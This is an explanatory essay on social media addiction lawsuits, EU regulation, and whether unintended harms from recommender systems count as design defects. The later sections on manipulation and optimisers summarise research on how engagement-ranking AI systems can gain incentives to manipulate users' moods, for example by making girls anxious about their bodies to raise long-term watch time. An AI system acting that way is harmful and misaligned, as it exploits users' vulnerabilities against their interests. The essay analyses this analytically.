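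When the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have acted with malice, oppression or fraud, or have approved such conduct. A junior employee's state of mind isn't enough, so a worried chat between two of Meta's researchers would matter mainly as evidence of what their superiors had been told.

### The case of K.G.M.

K.G.M., also called Kaley, a 20-year-old from Chico, California, brought the first social media addiction case to reach a jury. She said she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), an NPR report. She testified that she would run to the bathroom at school to check how many likes her posts had, and that she constantly compared herself with others, used beauty filters, and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed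 flaws in one's appearance. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and filters. She also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before the trial.

Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, mainly disputed causation. The plaintiff's medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. The companies also argued that there is no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness.

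The jurors answered seven questions about each company. Those in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) were, in slightly simplified form:

1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in the harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
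4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users wouldn't realise this?
5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have given one?
7. Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in the harm?

The jurors answered yes to all seven questions for both Meta and YouTube. None of the questions was about intent. The jurors also didn't have to decide that Instagram was the main cause of her problems, since a harm can have several substantial factors. A juror who believed that the abuse at home had hurt her more could still have answered yes to questions 2 and 7.

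The ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) reported that the jurors found, by 10 votes to 2, that both companies knew their designs were dangerous. The answer to Question 3 can't establish that, because jurors could answer yes if the companies only should have known. Better evidence comes from a separate form, *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, on which the jurors found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. All three require some awareness of wrongdoing, but the jurors didn't have to specify which one they found.

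The jurors awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. The Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* puts Meta's share at 70%, or $4.2 million, and Google's at 30%, or $1.8 million. Meta earned about as much as its share from advertising every 17 minutes in 2023.

On 9 June, Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., quotes the ruling in *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). Kuhl upheld the punitive damages against Meta because there was substantial evidence of "a willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of young users. This kind of malice, which can also apply to drunk drivers, did not require proof that Meta wanted to harm K.G.M.

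Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Google said YouTube planned to do the same. A week later, NewsRadio 1000 KTOK's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported that both companies were appealing.

### What one verdict can't settle

Even if the jury was right about K.G.M., the verdict doesn't show that Instagram harms the average teenager. The Dutch diary studies found large differences between adolescents, and lawyers who can choose among thousands of clients are unlikely to start with a typical one. Conversely, if a platform seriously harmed one user in a thousand and slightly helped the rest, surveys would find an average benefit, but the harmed user would still have a good case.

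Population studies can help a little with individual cases. In the British study that Haidt and Rausch rely on, the heaviest users among the girls were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as the lightest. If social media caused the whole difference, 62% of the depressed heavy users (1 − 1/2.65) would not have been depressed if they had used it lightly. A juror who knew nothing else about one of these girls could conclude that social media had more likely than not caused her depression. But if other differences between the groups explain part of the gap, and the true ratio is only 1.5, the share falls to 33%. What a juror should believe before hearing about the particular girl therefore depends on how much confounding there is in the surveys, which is disputed.

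Jurors hear a great deal that surveys don't record, such as the visits to the school bathroom. This evidence can make them more confident than the statistics alone would justify, and sometimes that added confidence is warranted. But they can't see how K.G.M. would have turned out after the same childhood without Instagram. A trial can't provide that comparison, though an experiment can provide an equivalent for a group of people.

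In a newsletter quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), the psychologist Jacqueline Nesi writes that a small number of people can't stop using social media even though it seriously impairs their lives, and that "addiction" may be the right word for them but not for the vast majority. This view is compatible with both the verdict and small average effects. Nesi thinks that keeping the word for these cases makes it easier to hold companies to account. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, concludes that bans and sweeping lawsuits are the wrong way to help such a small group. That doesn't follow from Nesi's point, because one of the main purposes of injury lawsuits is to compensate the few people whom a product injures.

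The verdict is even weaker evidence about engagement ranking. The jurors considered the "design or operation" of each platform as a whole and did not have to decide whether K.G.M. would have been better off with a chronological feed. Some may have blamed the notifications and others the beauty filters.

### The cases that followed

K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test case that lawyers on both sides use to estimate what the rest are worth. NPR reported about 2,000 related lawsuits. If each ended in a $6 million verdict, the total would be $12 billion. The next cases gave no reason to expect that total but did little to rule it out.

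The second plaintiff, a Florida boy known as R.K.C., dropped his claims against Meta in July, days before jury selection, and Meta paid him nothing. He had already reached confidential settlements with Google, TikTok and Snap. According to the Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026), Meta had argued that he opened his accounts about six months before he sued, and averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook. Such light use makes it hard to attribute a user's troubles to infinite scroll.

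Jury selection began on 28 October in a trial over the claims of two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube, and S.J. had settled with Meta. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with K.D.B. on 30 October, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Snap agreed to settle on 2 November, before the jury had heard the case. The terms were not disclosed, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026). The first school district chosen for a trial had also settled with all the companies.

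A confidential settlement is poor evidence of a claim's merits, because companies settle weak cases to save money and strong ones to avoid a verdict. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Daily Journal that settlements partly defeat the purpose of bellwether trials. He also said he wasn't "putting a lot of stock" in any of the outcomes until the appeal courts had ruled.

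Courts in New Mexico have ordered Meta to pay much larger sums, but over different complaints. On 24 March 2026, the day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and failing to protect children from predators. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) points out that this was a penalty for breaking consumer protection law, whereas the Californian verdict was about features that cause addiction. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about its data privacy and its treatment of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal against both. Because the second penalty is so large and has nothing to do with teenagers' self-esteem, adding it to the other awards would give a very misleading idea of what courts have decided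 about mental health.

### Can a court separate design from content?

The appeals will probably depend more on speech law than on psychology. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Before it passed, a New York court had held a company liable for its users' messages because it deleted some of them. That ruling gave companies a reason to delete nothing, which is partly why Congress passed Section 230. The First Amendment to the US Constitution separately protects publishers' decisions about which lawful speech to carry.

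Kuhl separated content from design. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) describes a 2025 order on expert witnesses in which Kuhl wrote that a company can't be negligent merely for allowing certain content to appear, but let experts testify about the platforms' design. At the trial, jurors were told repeatedly not to consider content. Kuhl later found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta replied that the plaintiff's theory "attempts to improperly circumvent Section 230 and the First Amendment", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*.

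In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Masnick argues that the distinction between a platform's features and its content "falls apart completely". He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, on which every video shows paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it or sue, because the features do harm only through the content they deliver. He concludes that a lawsuit about features is therefore a lawsuit about content.

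The thought experiment shows that content is necessary for the harm, but not that design is irrelevant. A fairer test would keep the videos the same and change the feature. If a girl watched until two with autoplay on, but would have gone to bed at eleven if the videos had stopped by themselves, then autoplay caused the extra three hours of viewing. American courts have also declined to treat the involvement of content as a complete defence in every case. In 2016 a federal appeals court let a woman sue a networking website for failing to warn her that rapists were using it to find victims, even though they had found her through the profile she posted there.

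Masnick's argument is much stronger for ranking than for autoplay. A ranker chooses what to show people, as an editor does, while autoplay only plays what is already in the queue. Goldman, whom Masnick quotes, calls the line between design choices and decisions about publishing other people's content "illusory". In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a feed that a company curates by its own content standards as expression, but expressly did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. A pure engagement ranker would be close to the second kind. Real rankers mix the two. X, for example, also filters out spam and violent material.

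The companies' two defences are also hard to combine. A company has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection the more its ranked feed counts as its own speech, but Section 230 protects it only from liability for information that someone else provided. A federal appeals court used this reasoning in 2024 to revive part of a lawsuit against TikTok over the death of a ten-year-old girl who had copied a dangerous challenge.

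Jessica Nall, a technology lawyer who commented on R.K.C.'s case for the Daily Journal, said that someone who used an app only briefly would probably have to blame harmful content, and so risk having the claim barred by Section 230. The design theory works best for people who spent hours on an app. A girl who lost sleep every night would have a much stronger design claim than one who saw a few dozen posts about self-harm, even if the posts did more damage.

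Masnick also fears for small websites, because every forum sorts its posts somehow, if only by putting the newest first. A small forum would probably win such a case, since it could hardly foresee that listing posts by date would make anyone ill. But it might not be able to afford a trial like K.G.M., which took almost eight weeks. Section 230 is valuable in practice largely because it lets a judge dismiss a case before the expensive part begins, and losing that protection would hurt small sites more than Meta.

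### Europe's rules on foreseeable effects

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids several of these problems, because a regulator can enforce it without an injured plaintiff. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must, at least once a year, assess the risks from their design and algorithms, and they must take reasonable measures to reduce them. The risks include "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on minors and serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. A company can therefore break the law by failing to look for a harm, even if no one proves that the harm occurred. These platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

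A separate rule prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The preamble to the Act says such practices distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", so a company can't defend a confusing menu by showing that it meant well. The European Commission can fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach that was intentional or negligent. Negligence is therefore enough for a very large fine. American law sets roughly the same threshold for ordinary compensation, and California sets a higher one for punitive damages.

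The Commission opened an investigation into TikTok in February 2024. Two years later it announced a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design broke the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It thought TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' wellbeing, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. It also thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss, which fits the company's internal figures on its 60-minute prompt. TikTok called the Commission's description of its platform false and said it would contest the findings. A preliminary finding doesn't establish a breach, because the company can still inspect the evidence, reply and offer changes.

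The Commission needs only a suspicion to open an investigation. In May 2024 it also opened one into Facebook and Instagram, partly over whether their algorithms encourage addictive behaviour in children and lead them down "rabbit holes" of similar content.

The Commission has to say what a reasonable company would change, but it doesn't have to show that an app made any particular child ill. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. There is little evidence that such changes improve mood, so the unsettled population-level science may matter more in the Commission's case than it did in the Los Angeles trial, where the jury had to decide only about K.G.M.

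## Must a harm be intended to count as a design problem?

Courts ask about a company's state of mind to decide who should pay. An engineer deciding whether to change a feed may have good reason to do so even if nobody has behaved badly. Public debate often confuses these two decisions, with critics wrongly treating harm as proof of the company's guilt and companies wrongly concluding that the product is fine because they meant no harm.

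### Degrees of intent

Kentucky alleges that TikTok changed its ranking to show fewer people it considered unattractive. Suppose it did, and that the change lowered some girls' self-esteem. The people who approved it could have had any of these attitudes to the harm:

- **Aiming at it.** They wanted girls to feel worse, perhaps because insecure girls watch more.
- **Foreseeing it.** They expected some girls to feel worse, regretted it and thought the change was worth it.
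- **Recklessness or indifference.** They knew there was a risk and went ahead without checking, or without caring.
- **Unawareness.** The effect on viewers never occurred to them.

A company that did not know about a harm has a good excuse if nobody could have expected it, but a poor one if a short survey would have revealed it. A company can also fit several of these descriptions at once, because a researcher may foresee a harm that the executive who approves the feature has never heard of.

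People often say that social media companies harm teenagers on purpose, though hardly any critic accuses the companies of aiming to make teenagers miserable. An experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe may explain why. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. In one version of the story, the chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment, replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment, and goes ahead. Of the people who read this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would instead help the environment and the chairman was just as indifferent, 77% of readers said he did not help it intentionally.

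The chairman's state of mind is the same in both stories, so people seem to call a side effect intentional partly because they disapprove of it. Someone who says that Instagram hurts girls on purpose may therefore mean that the company knows about the harm and doesn't care. This makes intent an awkward test for whether a design is bad, because people may first decide that the design is bad and then infer the intent.

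### Defect, blame and manipulation

Whether a design has a defect, whether anyone is to blame for it and whether anyone manipulated the users are separate questions. The Chinese video platform that recruited celebrities to tell people to go to bed was trying to reduce late-night use, but the campaign increased it. The campaign had a defect, but it is hard to blame people for a result that surprised nearly everyone. An executive who orders a feature in the hope of making teenagers insecure deserves blame even if the feature turns out to have no effect.

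Manipulation doesn't require harm either. Suppose an app secretly chose duller videos after midnight so that the fifteen-year-old would get bored and go to sleep. The app would be manipulating her, but she would probably be better off.

### The case for requiring intent

Every design has side effects. Any weight X gives to replies promotes some posts and demotes others, and a chronological feed favours people who post constantly. If a bad effect on somebody were enough to condemn a design, no design would be acceptable. Users also make choices, such as which accounts to follow. On this view, a decent designer differs from a malicious one in what they are trying to achieve.

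A designer's aims also affect what they do next. One who wants teenagers to feel insecure will look for another method if the first fails, while one who merely accepts their insecurity as a side effect will welcome a design that avoids it.

The philosophical doctrine of double effect supports this position. It holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. In a standard example, one pilot bombs a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die, and another bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. Many people think only the second pilot acts wrongly, even if the same number of civilians die.

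The doctrine excuses companies less than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that the good must be large enough to justify the harm, and that plausible versions also require people to minimise the harm and consider less harmful alternatives. A doctor can't justify giving a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones by saying he only intended to relieve the pain. A company that foresees harm to teenagers therefore has to explain why the benefit justified the harm and why a less harmful design wouldn't have worked.

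Traditional versions of the doctrine of double effect also forbid using a harm to achieve a good, which separates two cases that look alike. When a girl watches videos until 2 am, her tiredness the next day earns the company nothing, so it is a side effect. If dieting videos hold her attention by making her anxious about her body, a company that understood this and left the feed alone would come close to using her anxiety as a means, even if it regretted the harm. Philosophers have not solved the old problem of how closely a harm must be connected to the means to count as part of it.

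### The case for foreseeability

People can try to prevent any harm they can foresee, whether or not they intend it. Intent is also hard to establish in a company where hundreds of people work on one ranker. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could attribute intent to an AI system based on the goals of its designers, its users or the product itself. Alternatively, one could set intent aside and consider what harm was foreseeable, as in negligence law.

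The standard has to be whether a company could reasonably have expected the harm. If it were whether the company actually expected it, the easiest defence would be never to look for harm.

This approach also covers harms too small for anyone to bother intending. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of someone who stays on a platform against their own wishes and doesn't get the laundry done. One missed load of laundry is trivial, but the losses accumulate. Someone who lost 48 minutes a day, the average that Allcott and colleagues estimated, would lose a full year over 30 years.

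Foreseeability can't be the only test, though. The maker of a kitchen knife can foresee that some customers will cut themselves, but nobody thinks the knife should be blunt. The test also misses harms that nobody foresaw, which may continue until somebody fixes them.

### The case from safety engineering

Safety engineers consider a design defective if it predictably causes avoidable harm, whatever anyone knew when it was built. "Predictably" here means that the harm follows a pattern, so someone who understands the system today could forecast it. Air accident investigators work in much the same way, because their job is to prevent future crashes rather than to assign blame.

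A recommender can work as specified and still have a design defect, because the specification itself can be faulty. An engagement ranker that raises engagement does what its engineers asked, but its specification doesn't account for how the viewer feels afterwards, which is important.

Separating defects from blame may also help companies find problems sooner, because a team will report a harmful feature more readily if doing so doesn't mean admitting wrongdoing.

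Treating an unintended harm as a design problem need not excuse anyone. In an online discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Finding the defect comes first, and investigators can then ask who should have caught it.

### The case from incentives and competition

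A fourth group thinks that explaining a harm takes more than finding a culprit, or even a faulty design. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) distinguish three perspectives on the risks of a technology. Misuse means that someone uses it unethically, most clearly out of malice, and an accident means that it behaves in ways nobody intended. The structural perspective concerns how a technology changes people's incentives, and how existing incentives affect the way people build and use it.

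Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing the project. A better vision system would not have removed that pressure. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

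One suggested test is whether the risk would remain if one person or company behaved differently. Suppose a girl spends an hour a night on each of two video apps, and one of them switches off autoplay and loses 20 minutes of her time. If she moves three-quarters of that time to the other app, as people who left Facebook did, her total use falls by only 5 minutes. If both apps make the change and she has no third app to use, it falls by 40. A company acting alone therefore loses 20 minutes of her use but reduces her total by only 5, which is a good reason to regulate the whole industry. Meta's settlement reflects the same logic, since part of the payment depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar restrictions.

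But competition doesn't explain every design choice. YouTube limited repetitive videos about body types for American teenagers without waiting for TikTok to do the same, and a girl who stops getting one dieting video after another benefits even if she spends just as long on YouTube. Competitive pressure can help explain a bad decision, such as the one somebody at Uber made to switch off the brake, but it doesn't mean there were no other options.

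These four positions conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly address different questions. Intent and foreseeability matter mainly for assigning blame, safety engineering for deciding whether something needs fixing, and incentives for identifying who can fix it.

### Can there be manipulation without a manipulator?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly" by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuaders offer reasons and coercers remove options, usually openly, but manipulators hide their influence, so the target can't take it into account. Susser and colleagues think this damages people's autonomy, their ability to make their own choices for reasons they recognise.

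Internal Facebook documents, which an Australian newspaper revealed in 2017, discussed detecting when young people felt "useless" or "a failure". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. If a company deliberately advertised diet pills to girls at such moments, that would be manipulation under almost any definition. Suppose instead that a ranker learned by trial and error that dieting videos do well late on Sunday evenings, when many girls happen to feel like failures. Nobody would have intended to exploit that feeling, so under a definition that requires intent, nobody would have manipulated the girls, although the effect on them might be much the same.

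The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks the definition is wrong to require secrecy, since a guilt trip is manipulative even when the victim can see exactly what is going on. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence. A person tries to manipulate someone if and only if:

1. the person aims to get the other to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. the person disregards whether that method reveals to the other any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

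By this standard, a notification isn't manipulative if designers send it to show a user that she has a reason to open the app, such as a message from her sister, but it is if they send it to increase engagement whether or not she has a reason.

An obvious objection to Klenk's definition is that it makes most advertising and a lot of parenting manipulative. Klenk accepts that the definition is broad and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. This reply is consistent, but it weakens the accusation, because if a father who distracts a toddler from sweets is also a manipulator, calling Instagram manipulative doesn't establish that it should change.

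The 2021 definition still requires someone with an aim. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces the aim with a function, so that a system built to hold people's attention can be manipulative whatever its designers intended. He also replaces "careless" with "indifferent", because many manipulators plan with great care. YouTube's "watch next" recommendations count as manipulative because the system chooses videos without regard to showing viewers good reasons to watch. Klenk acknowledges that it is still hard to avoid classifying too many AI systems as manipulative.

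Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) offers a way to narrow which unintended harms count as design problems. It describes a hypothetical Instagram engineer who builds a ranker to find videos that interest people and is unaware that it has started showing them extremist propaganda, which holds the attention of both supporters and horrified opponents. It also describes Daniel, who is three months sober and suddenly becomes desperate for a drink when he sees a stranger who looks like his former drinking partner. The stranger hasn't manipulated him, because the effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way. The ranker, however, shows propaganda partly because it gets people to watch more than they would rationally choose to.

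In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent risks including accidents. For example, if a ranker showed a girl a random item that happened to upset her and keep her watching, a definition based only on incentives, secrecy and harm would count this as manipulation. But they also find no agreed way to measure a system's intent, so including it has problems too.

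More recent work on chatbots tends to attribute the steering to the system itself. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. An engagement-ranked feed only partly fits this definition, because most people know that the app is designed to hold their attention, even if they don't know why a particular video appeared.

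The definition of manipulation matters less to the question of self-esteem than one might expect. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock argue that people can be fully autonomous while being manipulated, so any loss of autonomy has to be demonstrated with evidence. The same is true of any loss of self-esteem. Proof that a feed manipulates people would not show that it makes them feel worse about themselves, which it could do without manipulating anyone.

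### Can an optimiser have a purpose its makers lack?

Carroll and colleagues distinguish a system's incentives from its intent. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward in training. Researchers can find incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows leading from the system's actions to its reward and checking what lies along each path. If a path passes through a user's mood, the system has an incentive to affect that mood.

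A ranker's incentives depend on the period its reward covers. A ranker rewarded for watch time on a single video has an incentive to choose videos that provoke an immediate reaction, such as anger. One rewarded for watch time over the next month also has an incentive to change the viewer, for example by making a girl more anxious about her body, if anxious girls watch more. Carroll and colleagues warn that companies may create an incentive to change viewers by switching to long-term measures, even if they aim to reduce clickbait.

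A system can have an incentive for a behaviour without intending it, because it may never discover the behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects its objective. They also describe a stricter test by Ashton, inspired by criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

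A typical watch-time ranker could meet all four conditions for keeping a girl watching, but not for making her sad, because it has no record of sadness to observe. It would keep showing her dieting videos if they stopped upsetting her but still held her attention, and would drop them if they still upset her but no longer held her attention. So it pursues her attention, as its makers want, and her sadness makes no difference to what it shows.

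In a weaker sense, a feature can have a purpose that nobody intended if it exists because of its effect. Some moths, for example, have eye-like spots on their wings because the spots startle birds, though no moth planned them. A/B tests can select designs in a similar way. If one version of a feed makes girls anxious, and anxious girls watch more, that version will tend to beat the others even if no engineer considered anxiety and nothing in the software represents it. Carroll and colleagues likewise suggest that repeated retraining and tuning could push a system towards profitable long-term manipulation even if each model optimises only for the short term.

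An optimiser can therefore acquire a function that its makers neither chose nor know about. Whether any current feed works by making people anxious is an empirical question. One test would be to compare how highly the ranker places dieting videos that cause anxiety and equally well-made ones that don't.

Responsibility still rests with people rather than software. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of systems whose behaviour they can't predict. The Cardiff article calls the algorithm the manipulator, but concludes that companies must take proper precautions before releasing one.

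### Doesn't every popular product make someone unhappy?

The main objection to judging designs without reference to intent is that if harming someone were enough to make a product defective, almost every product would be defective and the word would be useless. Some unhappy users were not harmed by the product. If 10% of teenagers would have persistently low moods in any case, an app with 10 million teenage users will have a million unhappy ones without harming anybody. Other products do cause unhappiness and are still acceptable. Losing at chess upsets players, and many good novels make people cry.

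The objection succeeds against anyone who merely counts unhappy users. It fails if a harm has to meet further conditions before it counts as a design problem:

- **Causation.** The feature makes people worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- **Foreseeability.** A competent designer could expect the harm to occur or continue.
- **A feasible alternative.** Some other design would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.
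- **Avoidability.** Users can't easily avoid the harm themselves.
- **Proportion.** The harm is large compared with the benefits that the alternative would sacrifice.

Whether a feature causes harm can depend on what it is compared with. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender means random posts, a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Naming a specific alternative largely solves this problem. Someone who wants to limit repetitive dieting videos has to show that girls would be better off with the limit, but doesn't need to know how they would have fared if Instagram didn't exist.

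A foreseeability test can disagree with the safety engineers' view that a defect doesn't depend on what anyone knew, but only until somebody discovers the harm. After that, continued harm is foreseeable, so the design is defective whether or not anyone could have predicted the harm earlier. Whether the company is to blame for harm before the discovery depends on what it should have found out, and when.

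A clearly labelled jar of peanut butter isn't defective, even though peanuts can kill people with an allergy, because the label lets those people easily avoid it while everyone else can enjoy it. Without the label, the same peanut butter would be a serious hazard. A feed is harder to label, because the risk depends on which videos come next and on who is watching.

Judging whether a recommender system's harms are proportionate to its benefits can't be purely technical. Two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about how many evenings of slightly better entertainment justify one case of depression. But that trade-off is the right thing to argue about, rather than whether Mark Zuckerberg meant well.

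### Three cases

The table shows how the conditions apply to a distressed teenager whose feed fills with dieting videos, to notifications that make people lose sleep, and to a girl who is sad after seeing a friend's holiday photographs in a chronological feed.

| | Dieting videos | Night notifications | Holiday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the feature cause the harm? | Probably, for vulnerable teenagers | Yes, when it wakes people or keeps them up | The photographs do, but their order doesn't |
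| Could a designer expect it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a feasible alternative? | Limit repetition | Deliver them in the morning | Not without hiding friends' news |
| Can users easily avoid it? | No | Many adults can, but teenagers may struggle | Usually, by muting the friend |
| Is the harm out of proportion? | Probably | Yes, except for urgent messages | Probably not |

The evidence for causation is the weakest part of the dieting case. The TikTok audit and the experiments on body image make the harm plausible, but no trial has limited such videos for a random group of distressed teenagers and measured the result. How much this gap matters depends on how much the remedy would worsen the feed. Suppose a limit would make the feed slightly duller for 10,000 vulnerable teenagers and had a one-in-three chance of preventing 30 eating disorders among them. The expected benefit would be 10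 fewer eating disorders, which seems well worth a slightly duller feed. A limit that also removed advice and accounts of recovery would need stronger evidence.

The teenager can do little about it except reject the videos one by one. This is a design problem even if nobody intended it. Whether it is also manipulation depends on the definition. It is under Klenk's later view, but Susser and colleagues require that somebody intended it.

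Night notifications are the clearest of the three cases, although they have nothing to do with the order of posts in a feed. Suppose an app tells a million teenagers at 1 am that someone has liked their photographs, and the sound wakes one in fifty of them. It has interrupted 20,000 nights with news that could have waited until morning, and any designer could have predicted this. A teenager may leave her sound on in case a friend needs her, which weakens the best defence, that people can silence their phones. The company can solve the problem by holding back notifications about likes until morning while still letting messages through. If it refuses because the 1 am notifications bring people back to the app, those notifications are also manipulative by Klenk's test.

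The girl looking at the holiday photographs may be as sad as the girl watching dieting videos, and her sadness is as foreseeable. But the feed shows her the photographs because her friend posted them that afternoon, and the only way to spare her would be to hide good news from people who mostly enjoy it. Her envy is unpleasant but an ordinary part of having friends, and she can mute the friend for a week if she wants to.

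The answer could change if the app kept the photographs at the top of her feed for days because she kept going back to them, since it could then easily show her something else. Even if showing her those photographs is not a design problem, the platform as a whole could still have one. Many small, ordinary comparisons might add up to a harm that no single feature causes, even without a ranked feed, as in Facebook's early years at American colleges. The alternative to consider would then be a different kind of platform, or a later age for joining one.
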